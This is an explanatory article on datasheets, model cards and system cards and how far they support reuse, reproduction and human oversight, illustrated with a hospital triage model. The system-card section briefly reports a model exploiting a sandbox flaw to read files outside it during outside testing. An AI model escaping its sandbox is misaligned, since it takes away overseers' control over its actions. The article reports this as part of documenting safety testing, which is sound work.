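# Dataset and benchmark documentation for reuse, reproduction and human oversight

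## What documentation is expected to do

Documentation in machine learning is the written record that accompanies a dataset, a trained model or a benchmark. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as patient records or photographs, from which a computer program can learn, and a trained model is the program that results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A datasheet contains answers to set questions about why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card briefly states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Benchmark documentation covers what the makers wanted to measure, how they built the test, and the settings used to produce a given score.

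Electronics manufacturers supply each component with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets. The datasheet was meant to get dataset creators to reflect on their choices, ideally before collecting any data, and to give users enough information to avoid unintentional misuse. Helping others reproduce results was a secondary aim. The datasheet was not offered as proof of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and Pushkarna and colleagues added data cards in 2022, according to the short history in *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating such cards automatically.

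Supporters of these documents also expect them to improve human oversight. This is a larger claim than saying they produce fuller records, and there is much less evidence for or against it.

### A triage model moves to another hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The vendor trained it on several years of visits to a different hospital. Each example in the dataset pairs what a nurse noted on arrival (age, pulse, main complaint) with what happened afterwards, such as admission to intensive care. The vendor scored the model on visits kept out of training and advertises the score.

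That score describes the other hospital's patients. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, a systematic review of triage models in emergency departments, found that most studies relied on past records from a single center and that few checked whether a model worked equally well across age, sex or existing illness. Performance can fall when a model is used at another hospital. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* tested models for appendicitis in children at a second hospital and found that their predictions were worse there, partly because appendicitis was more common in one dataset than in the other.

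Commercial products vary in the same way. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals use. Across 227,091 inpatient stays in four health systems, the area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only a low share of the alerts pointed to real cases, and the researchers advised each hospital to run its own validation. A document that a vendor writes before the sale cannot include the results of that validation, but it can include the facts that would lead a hospital to run one.

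Different people need different facts about the triage model and its data. A data scientist who wants to train a new model on the same visits needs to know which patients the dataset leaves out and who assigned the urgency labels. The hospital's engineers need the intended use, the expected inputs, and disaggregated results, meaning separate test results for groups such as children or the very old. The triage nurse needs to know which rankings to distrust, and has little use for a page of statistics in the middle of a shift. A researcher who doubts the advertised score needs the test cases, the scoring rule and the software settings. A regulator needs the evidence behind the vendor's claims and the name of whoever is responsible for them.

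### Reuse, reproduction and oversight

Reuse means using a dataset, model or benchmark for a purpose other than the one its makers built it for. The data scientist who uses the triage records to predict bed shortages is reusing a dataset. A hospital that runs an adult triage model on children is reusing a model, even if no one there realizes it.

Reproduction means reaching a study's conclusions again from its description and whatever data and code its authors shared. Under the definition in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), independent investigators reproduce an experiment by following the documentation that the original investigators shared. The paper counts text, code and data as documentation, and it grades a reproduction by which of these the second team had. Rebuilding a dataset, by contrast, means collecting new data by following the documented procedure of an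 existing dataset. Gebru and colleagues thought a datasheet could make this possible for researchers who have no access to the original dataset.

Human oversight is a person's informed ability to judge a system and to correct, restrict or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so complete documentation does not make oversight effective by itself. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

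Oversight happens in three places, and documentation reaches each differently. Engineers judge a system before deployment, when they can still reject it, retrain it or limit it to certain patients. Once the system is running, nurses and physicians supervise it case by case, and their managers look for patterns over months. Outside bodies such as regulators and auditors work from records and seldom see an individual patient's case. They act through orders and penalties.

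Gaube and colleagues divide oversight somewhat differently, into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Their examples are a radiologist who corrects a machine-written report, a designer who watches for declining accuracy, and a hospital compliance officer who orders retraining after reading patient reports. All three oversee a system already in use. The hospital decides whether to buy the system before then, when it may have little information beyond the vendor's documents.

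*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions an overseer must meet: the power to affect the outcome, knowledge of the risk and its remedy, enough self-control to carry out the remedy, and the intention to do so. Documentation contributes mainly to knowledge. A nurse who has read that the model does badly on infants still cannot oversee it if the screen offers no way to change the ranking.

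### From record to action

The triage model's training data included very few children. Seven things have to go right for this fact to protect a child in the waiting room.

1. The vendor records the fact.
2. The record is true.
3. The record is current, so that it describes the version the hospital runs.
4. The person who needs the fact can find it.
5. That person reads it.
6. That person understands what it implies for young patients.
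7. Somebody acts on it, for example by switching the ranking off for children.

Even if each of the seven steps in this chain succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). At eight times in ten, it would succeed about 21% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent, and a careless vendor probably fails at several of them together. But a survey that counts filled-in fields covers only the first step.

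*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) described a similar chain long before model cards existed. It examines laws that force organizations to publish facts about their products and practices. For such a law to work, an organization must produce the information, users must notice it, consider it and act on it, and the organization must then recognize their response and change what it does.

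Fung and colleagues' example of successful disclosure is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post hygiene grades of A, B or C in their windows since the late 1990s. Diners moved toward restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to the hospital with food-related illness. Publishing hospitals' medical errors was less successful. Errors were hard to define and easy to hide, and most patients ignored the report cards and asked their doctor or family instead. Fung and colleagues concluded that disclosure works when it reaches people at the time and place of a decision they already make. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a later book on eighteen such policies, found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

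The 2004 paper also separates effects from effectiveness. A disclosure policy has effects if it observably changes anybody's choices, and it is effective only if those changes significantly advance its purpose. A model card that prompts an engineer to ask the vendor a question has had an effect, but this does not show whether patients are safer.

In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024) ask that documents be comparable with one another, legible to their audience, useful for action, and up to date. Several of them had designed earlier documentation formats. They want documentation to be mandatory, though they call it "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability.

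Truth gets less attention in these four principles, and it may be the hardest step for a reader to check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research on model reuse that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and performance in independent deployments.

The steps can also conflict. Norval (2022) warns that too much disclosure can make the useful material hard to find, so a vendor who adds forty pages to satisfy step one may lose the reader at step five.

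### Four routes to better governance

The broadest review of the subject is by Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, who work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organization. They analyzed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, with some overlap, because a few proposals came with a study of their own. (Their published list shows 21 empirical studies, as does their report version.)

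Winecoff and a coauthor chose publications by purposeful sampling, which means they looked for the most informative work instead of collecting everything that met fixed criteria. They started from a systematic review of documentation methods relevant to EU regulation and from the references of an industry guidance project, then followed citations, asked experts and searched two conference archives. They stopped when new papers added no new themes. For the qualitative coding, Winecoff labeled passages with terms such as "discoverability" or "intended use", and the two then grouped the labels into larger themes. This is a sound way to map arguments and obstacles, but it cannot yield an average effect. They also say that other researchers might have drawn different conclusions from the same papers.

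The map has four "theories of change", or routes by which documentation could improve governance:

- Documentation could inform people further down the line. The hospital learns what the triage model is for and whether its own patients resemble those in the training data.
- It could help teams work together, by giving the hospital's engineers, clinicians and lawyers a common starting point for questions.
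- It could prompt ethical reflection, in those who write the document as well as those who read it. A developer who has to describe the patients in a dataset may notice who is missing.
- It could improve development and governance in general, because written reasons make for more careful choices, spare colleagues from repeating failed work and give auditors something to examine.

Winecoff and Bogen call the evidence directly linking documentation to better governance "limited", and in the report version they describe the support for the four mechanisms as "mixed". Their list of publications helps explain why. Of the 37 frameworks, 26 were evaluated only by a feasibility analysis, in which somebody filled in the template for an example to show that it could be done. Four had no evaluation, and only seven included a study with practitioners. Of the 21 empirical studies listed, eleven took place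 in controlled research settings, six studied practitioners in their workplaces, three analyzed published documents, and one combined workplace research with published documents. These designs can reveal what people write, notice and misunderstand, but they are poorly suited to showing whether a deployed system did less harm.

The studies found failures at most points of the chain. Fewer than 30% of public model cards in one analysis contained evaluation results. Some published documentation gave the wrong license. In a usability study, one participant expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching, and many non-technical practitioners could not correctly identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Practitioners who did recognize an ethical problem often lacked the authority to change the product. Winecoff and Bogen attribute much of this to weak incentives and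 lack of time among the people who write the documentation.

The thin evidence has already affected US health policy. From January 2025, US rules required certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's developer and funder, its intended population, its training data, its known risks and its measured performance. The federal office in charge, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), then proposed to drop these requirements, which it calls an AI "model card". According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the administration's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule of October 2026 eliminates the cards, as Pennic reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory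 Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Winecoff and Bogen's review does little to rebut the point about missing evidence, but it also gives no reason to think the cards were useless, and they had been in force for less than two years.

### Internal records and published documents

A developer's internal documentation differs from the documents it publishes, though writers often treat them as one. Winecoff and Bogen point out that a company can document a system completely and show the result to nobody. It can also publish a document that omits the most relevant details, even though its staff have recorded them. The triage vendor may hold an internal test showing poor results for children while its public model card gives only the average. In that case, better internal record-keeping would not help the hospital, although it could help the vendor's engineers or an auditor with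 the right to see the file.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors choose to disclose in the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The FactSheet has 23 open questions for companies that want to sell AI systems to public agencies. Two researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets, and the team interviewed 19 people involved in selling or buying these systems. Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score, but 22 earned the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those named a way of measuring performance.

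The sample is small and comes from vendors who volunteered, and the study did not track whether agencies bought better or worse systems as a result. Its interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition posts many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. Some vendors saw these as advertising, while others worried about competitors and legal exposure. Agency staff got more out of the documents when they treated a vague answer as the start of a conversation. One privacy specialist recalled a vendor who answered frankly, if imperfectly, because the company trusted that the questions were not a trap.

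## What a datasheet records about a dataset

Gebru and colleagues group the questions in a datasheet into seven parts that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They recommend that creators read all the questions first, then answer each part when they reach that stage. Creators can skip questions that do not apply and add others that suit their field.

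### The seven parts

The motivation section starts with the question "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and then covers who created the dataset and who funded it. Creators can answer these questions while still planning the dataset, and later users can compare the original purpose with their own. For example, if a triage model was built from records created for billing, a data scientist has reason to check whether the diagnoses reflect what staff saw or what insurers pay for.

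The composition questions cover what the dataset contains, and creators answer them after collecting the data. Creators state how many instances there are (an instance is a single example, such as one patient visit), whether these are a sample from a larger set, and whether any information is missing from individual instances. If the data describe people, creators also list any subpopulations the dataset identifies, such as age groups, and the size of each. A hospital would find the shortage of children in the triage data from these figures, before deciding which patients to use the model on.

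Creators also answer questions about collection once it is complete. They explain whether they observed the data directly, had people report it or inferred it from other data. They state when they collected the data and whether it was created in the same period, because a recent web crawl can gather old news articles. They also report how much the people who collected the data were paid, and whether the people in the data consented and can withdraw their consent. The answers help a user decide whether the data is too old for a new task and whether using it would be ethical.

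A datasheet records how the creators preprocessed, cleaned and labeled the data, and whether they kept the raw version. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text stored as a "bag of words", which keeps the words but loses their order. Anyone whose task depends on word order needs the raw text, and has to choose another dataset if the creators threw it away.

The part on uses in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet includes the question "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Creators also consider whether anything about the data could lead a future user to treat some group unfairly. Users need these answers before they choose a dataset for a new task.

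Creators complete the last two parts, distribution and maintenance, before they share the dataset, even within their own organization. The distribution part covers the license, any restrictions that third parties have imposed, and any export controls. A company's lawyers need this information to decide whether the company may train a product on the data. The maintenance part covers who looks after the dataset, how to reach them, whether there is an erratum (a published list of corrections), and what will happen to older versions. A team that plans to retrain its model every year can judge from these answers whether the dataset is likely to last.

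### Why the questions discourage yes/no answers

Many of the questions open with something that could be answered in one word, but most of these then ask for a description. A creator who reports errors or redundancies in the data, for instance, also has to describe them. A reader who saw only "yes" in answer to whether somebody validated the data would not know who checked it, how, or how many mistakes they found. Gebru and colleagues changed the wording after trying the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies and noting which ones did not serve their purpose.

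The trials also led Gebru and colleagues to move the questions in an early draft's section on legal and ethical considerations into the other parts, because product teams tended to avoid answering them. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced questions about compliance with factual ones that do not require a legal judgment. They oppose automating the process because they want creators to reflect on their choices. All of this came from about a year of drafting and feedback, without an experiment comparing different wordings.

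### A datasheet for BookCorpus, seven years late

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books that researchers from the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology downloaded from the ebook site Smashwords around 2014. Google later used it to train the influential language model BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Its creators described it in one short paragraph and six statistics, including the number of books (11,038) and words (984,846,357).

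*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) answers the datasheet questions for BookCorpus long after the dataset's release. Bandy and Vincent obtained the files from the creators' website through a security flaw, which they reported. They compared the files with BookCorpusOpen, a version of the dataset rebuilt in 2020, and with catalog data on 411,826 books listed on Smashwords in April 2021.

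Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. They looked for matching file names and then compared the files, which were identical in all but five cases. The duplicates may not have hurt the original project, which matched films with the books they came from, but repeated text is a known problem in training language models. The creators had also said they included only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, and 98 were empty.

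Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus violated the copyright restrictions on many of its books, which the dataset's creators had called free. They left the exact nature of the violations to legal experts. In the text, they found 788 copies of a sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to return to Smashwords and buy it, and 111 copies of another forbidding redistribution, even for non-commercial purposes. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 now cost money.

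Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 18.0% of BookCorpusOpen and 16.0% of the Smashwords catalog. This comparison is weaker evidence than the count of duplicates, because the BookCorpus percentages include the duplicate copies, and the catalog dates from seven years later and lists paid books as well as free ones.

The creators' own paragraph about the dataset already listed 2,865 romance books, more than a quarter of the total, but offered nothing to compare this with. It did not mention the duplicates, the empty files or the copyright notices, and it gave readers a wrong number of books.

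It is less clear how much the datasheet contributed. Its questions about redundancies and licenses directed Bandy and Vincent to the right places, but they got their answers by running software over the files. The original creators could have filled in the same form from memory and reported no redundancies in good faith. The detailed genre comparison answers a question that Bandy and Vincent added themselves. Some answers remained "unknown", including when the creators collected the books and whether they kept the raw data. Bandy and Vincent also could not be sure that their copy was the version used to train BERT.

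### Data statements, data cards and nutrition labels

Several other formats record much of the same information for different readers. Bender and Friedman introduced data statements in 2018 for language data. These focus more on people, including who spoke or wrote the text, who labeled it, and in what setting. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that their general questions can miss such facts, such as the labelers' native language.

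Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (*Data Cards*, 2022) designed a shorter document with 12 teams at Google, who produced 22 cards. A data card summarizes up to 31 aspects of a dataset in rows, with more detail toward the right, so that a reader can stop early. It is for engineers, reviewers and policy staff, including people who will never handle the data. Creators also state what they do not know. People in the Google studies wanted to know whether a fact was missing because nobody knew it or because the company was keeping it secret. Someone overseeing a system would order a test in the first case and demand the file in the second.

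Dataset nutrition labels are shorter than datasheets and resemble the panel on a food package. *SIEVE* (2025) describes them as modular summaries that show problems at a glance. Because they are brief, they give results without the method. Bandy and Vincent made both a label and a datasheet for BookCorpus. The label, a one-page panel headed "Dataset Facts", gives the number of unique books, and the full datasheet explains how they counted them.

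The available formats may not fit their users. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation tools and found that designers tended to offer very general tools that reflected their own needs more than those of users.

### How much creators fill in

The largest audit, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), examined Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, as it stood in March 2023. Each dataset there can have a "dataset card", a page with suggested headings. Only 30.9% of the 24,065 datasets had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

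Popular datasets also had fuller cards. All five recommended sections had content in 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may take more trouble over datasets that many people use, and the audit cannot separate the two. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. (At one point Yang and colleagues treat this as the share of cards that have such a section, which their own 86.0% rules out.)

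The text in a card is not always useful. Five people rated 150 of the cards for Yang and colleagues, giving the dataset descriptions an average of 2.92 out of 5 but preprocessing only 1.21. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a manual check of 321 Hugging Face cards, in which more than half of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of cards. Only 18% of the cards identified who had produced the source data.

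How much documentation an audit finds depends heavily on where the auditors look. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four platforms. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked 102 research papers that introduced datasets, using the fields of Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format. A language model filled in the fields from each paper, and at least three people checked every entry.

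| Fact about the dataset | Download pages checked by Rondina and colleagues | Papers checked by Arda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| License | 79% | 24% |
| Recommended or intended uses | 62% | 100% |
| Missing data | 50% | 13% |
| Period of collection | 19% | 26% |
| Sensitive data | 3% | 30% |

The two studies cover different datasets and define some fields differently. For example, Rondina and colleagues counted sensitive data only for datasets about people. Still, the license is usually on the download page, while warnings are more often in the paper. Arda and colleagues found that 95% of papers reported limitations and 74% reported known biases. Only 2% of the download pages mentioned uses to avoid, and none listed corrections or explained what happens to older versions. Papers and download pages both rarely gave the period of collection, so a user who reads both may still not learn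 how old the data are.

A practitioner interviewed for *Right the docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023) had worked with a popular voice dataset for some time before listening to the recordings and realizing that every speaker was North American, which the original paper had stated explicitly. *Right the docs* also compares the documentation of nine voice datasets. Eight recorded or implied the speakers' gender, two covered accent, and one covered age. Most of these documents would therefore give little help to a developer who wants to know whether a voice assistant will understand older people or regional accents. Reid and Williams chose the nine datasets for variety, so these counts do not give rates for voice datasets in general.

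Requiring documentation appears to make it more complete. Rondina and colleagues checked download pages and found a license for every dataset on the two platforms whose metadata included a license field, but for under half of those on Hugging Face. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares papers in scientific data journals with papers in the datasets track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that encourages authors to attach documentation. Limits on how far the data generalize appeared in 65% of the NeurIPS papers and 8% of the journal papers. The conference's rules may explain only part of this gap, because NeurIPS authors write for people who train models and journal authors often do not.

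Low scores can also reflect a strict standard. *VIDS* (2026) gives four well-known medical imaging datasets an average of 8% for provenance, the record of where data came from, who produced them and what was done to them. The same paper proposes the scoring standard, which calls for machine-readable details of each annotation. One of the four, the lung scan collection LIDC-IDRI, lacks these details even though its original publication describes how the annotators worked.

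### Missing facts and undiscovered errors

Creators cannot document information that nobody recorded. Gebru and colleagues note that finding bias often requires demographic information about the people in a dataset, which creators may lack because of privacy rules or because they took the data from websites. If the first hospital never noted which patients needed an interpreter, a datasheet written afterwards cannot show how many there were. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) includes sample datasheets for five popular speech datasets. For three of them, the existing documentation did not specify the equipment used for each recording, which matters for judging whether a system will work over a cheap phone.

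A true statement about a whole dataset can also mislead people who use only part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets, checking the documentation against each paper's own tables and the contents of the linked files. Some material that its creators described as the work of native speakers was machine-translated from English. One project processed Hausa and Swahili text in the same way, but only the Swahili met the project's own threshold for translation quality. A developer in northern Nigeria who read only the overall description would not know that the Hausa text had failed.

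Other problems appear only when someone compares several datasets. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (2026) traces the sources of 39 datasets of real and synthetic voices and finds that some share underlying recordings. An engineer who trains a deepfake detector on one dataset and tests it on another may therefore overestimate how well the detector handles new voices.

Even when a datasheet is complete and accurate, readers still have to decide whether the data are good enough, and *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) points out that datasheets provide no systematic way to do this. Creators also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. The BookCorpus team published a count of 11,038 books without mentioning the duplicates, and Bandy and Vincent's datasheet, which corrected the count, contains another error. It estimates that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, but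 the calculation uses 7,815 unique books instead of the 7,185 Bandy and Vincent had counted. With the right number, the estimate is about 3,210. Readers can catch this mistake only because Bandy and Vincent showed their calculation.

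## What a model card records about a model

A hospital can learn from a datasheet which patients appear in the triage data, but not how often the finished model is wrong. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a card of one or two pages with each model they release. At the time, users often discovered a model's failures for themselves. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems erred more often on some groups, including darker-skinned women.

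### The nine parts of the card

A card for the triage model might contain entries like these, all of them invented:

| Part of the card | Entry for the triage model |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3.1, March 2026; contact address for questions |
| Intended use | Helping nurses rank arriving patients by urgency; not for deciding who can go home |
| Factors | Age, need for an interpreter, make of pulse monitor; results available for age and interpreter only |
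| Metrics | Share of patients ranked wrongly; "urgent" means a risk score of 0.3 or more |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 visits kept out of training |
| Training data | Several years of visits to one hospital; 4% children |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age, by need for an interpreter, and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | A wrong ranking can delay care; a nurse makes the final decision |
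| Caveats and recommendations | No results yet from a second hospital |

The version number matters because test results for one version can mislead someone who uses another. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a classifier from Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed more equally across the groups such words describe.

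Under intended use, developers also list out-of-scope uses, especially ones that people might try. The second sample card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. It suggests harmless uses, such as finding cheerful pictures in an album, but rules out judging emotions because the people who labeled the training photographs recorded only how the faces looked.

Factors are anything that might change how well the model works, including groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, and the surroundings. Developers list the factors they consider relevant, then the ones they tested, and explain any difference. For the smile detector, the relevant factors included race, skin type, camera and lighting, but the public dataset had labels only for gender and age. A buyer can then test the model on the relevant factors that the developers did not test.

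The metrics part covers how the developers measured performance and why they chose those measures. If the model sorts cases into categories, they also give the decision threshold, the score at which a case moves from one category to another. A lower threshold for "urgent" would make the triage model miss fewer urgent patients (false negatives) but raise more false alarms (false positives). People can disagree about which error is worse. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, operators of a surveillance system worry most about missing a target, while the people under surveillance worry about false matches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting every type of error and stating which ones the developers tried hardest to avoid.

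Mitchell and colleagues also recommend evaluation data that includes difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for one workplace, developers could add a second test set with children, older people and others who rarely appear there. The requirements for training data are looser, because they accept that a company might keep its data secret and in that case ask at least for the shares of different groups in the data.

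The last two parts cover ethical considerations and remaining caveats. Developers state whether the model uses sensitive data or informs decisions about health and safety, what harms they foresee, and what they did to reduce them. If they considered a risk but could not estimate it, they should record that too.

Developers write model cards about their own models. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' integrity, and thought a standard format was unlikely to prevent misleading results in the near term. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such as outside audits.

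### How an average hides a group

Disaggregated results take up most of the space in Mitchell and colleagues' sample cards. Invented numbers for the triage model show why they matter:

| Patients | Visits | Wrong rankings | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Children | 200 | 34 | 17% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall rate is the average of the two group rates, weighted by each group's share of visits: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. A buyer who sees only the 5% cannot work out the two group rates. The 5% also applies only where one patient in five is a child. The same model would be wrong 9.5% of the time if half the patients were children, and 17% of the time at a children's hospital. A hospital that has both group rates can calculate the overall rate for its own patients, provided that the group rates are the same there, and its nurses know which patients' rankings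 to double-check.

Splitting the results by one factor at a time may still hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were male factory workers. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for "intersectional" results, which cover combinations of characteristics.

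In the triage example, suppose that 40 of the 200 children came from families who needed an interpreter, and that the model ranked 16 of them wrongly. The model's error rate is 40% for these children, compared with about 11% for the other 160 (18 errors). Because the group is small, its 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty due to sample size, is wide, running from about 26% to 55%, compared with 12% to 23% for all 200 children. Each further split leaves fewer cases per group, so the card should give the intervals as well as the rates.

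The smile detector had a similar problem with older men. Of the older men it labeled as smiling, a much larger share were not smiling than in any other group. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training on pictures of older men.

### What developers had filled in by 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the models on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of 74,970 model repositories (the pages that hold a model's files), 32,111 had a card. A caption in the paper gives this share as 42.8%, but the main text gives 44.2%. As with datasets, the documented models tended to be the popular ones, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

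| Section with content | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to explain how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. Even among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half had an evaluation section. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by roughly 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjusting for model type. Developers had written very few of the environmental sections themselves, because model-building software inserted most of them automatically.

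Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, the kind of average that disaggregated results were supposed to replace. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, had sentences reporting results. The true share is probably higher, because developers often put their scores in tables, which the researchers' software removed before analyzing the text. The software found sections by searching for keywords, which cannot show whether the content was correct or useful.

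### System cards for frontier models

Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish much longer documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a language model released in September, is more than 200 pages long. The smile detector had one task, so its developers could count its mistakes, but a language model can write software, give medical information or operate a computer. Much of the card is about the harm the model could do. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer systems, or get around restrictions on its own actions. A chapter on the model's welfare reports results from interviews about its circumstances and preferences.

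A system card also covers the safeguards and instructions that surround a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, and Anthropic states which of them it used for each test. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points) without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. On Anthropic's website, where the model has such instructions, the rate was 94% (±7 points). A company that relied on the second figure when building a counseling app without a system prompt would greatly overestimate how often the app responds appropriately.

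Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside testers also contributed. One tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and included it in the card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

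OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a list of changes. In the card's first four weeks, the company corrected scores on a health test it had set up wrongly, expanded its account of what its tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) could not establish, and added appendices on related products. Anthropic corrected its June card for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, including charts labelled with the wrong model's name. A card can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same, so anyone quoting a score needs to note the card's date as well as the model's version.

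Some of the information Mitchell and colleagues asked for is missing or brief. OpenAI describes its training data in a single sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. Anthropic's description is less than a page long and lists broad sources, such as public websites and text generated by other models, but not the shares of different groups.

Disaggregated results can be hard to find too. Anthropic ran a standard test of social bias, with questions about age, race, gender, disability and other characteristics. It reports 89.9% accuracy on questions that contain enough information to answer, and a bias score of −0.91%, where zero means that the model's errors lean neither toward nor away from stereotypes. Both numbers are for the whole test, so if the model leaned toward stereotypes about disability and away from stereotypes about race, the two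 could cancel out.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use cards to compare models. OpenAI cautions against comparing its results with those in its earlier cards, because the test questions and grading methods change. Many of its safety tests consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, so their error rates do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

The length is a problem for readers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents says Anthropic's June card is 319 pages long and mentions skipping parts of it. The November cards keep the same broad outline, judging by the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

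### Cards for models that other people change

Anthropic and OpenAI keep these models on computers they control, so they can add safeguards after release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download the model, train it further and post the result. Suppose the triage vendor downloads such a model and trains it to read nurses' notes. The original developer may have reported in the model card that the model refuses to give dangerous medical advice, but the extra training could have weakened that behavior.

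*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper, argues that a model card alone cannot govern these models because it informs people but sets no rules. The paper calls for adding an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and a license that makes the policy legally binding. It also criticizes many cards for warning in general terms that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. Developers often train a model on text from another model, or use another model to grade its answers, which can pass on biases and habits of refusal. The paper argues that cards rarely disclose these influences in a standard form.

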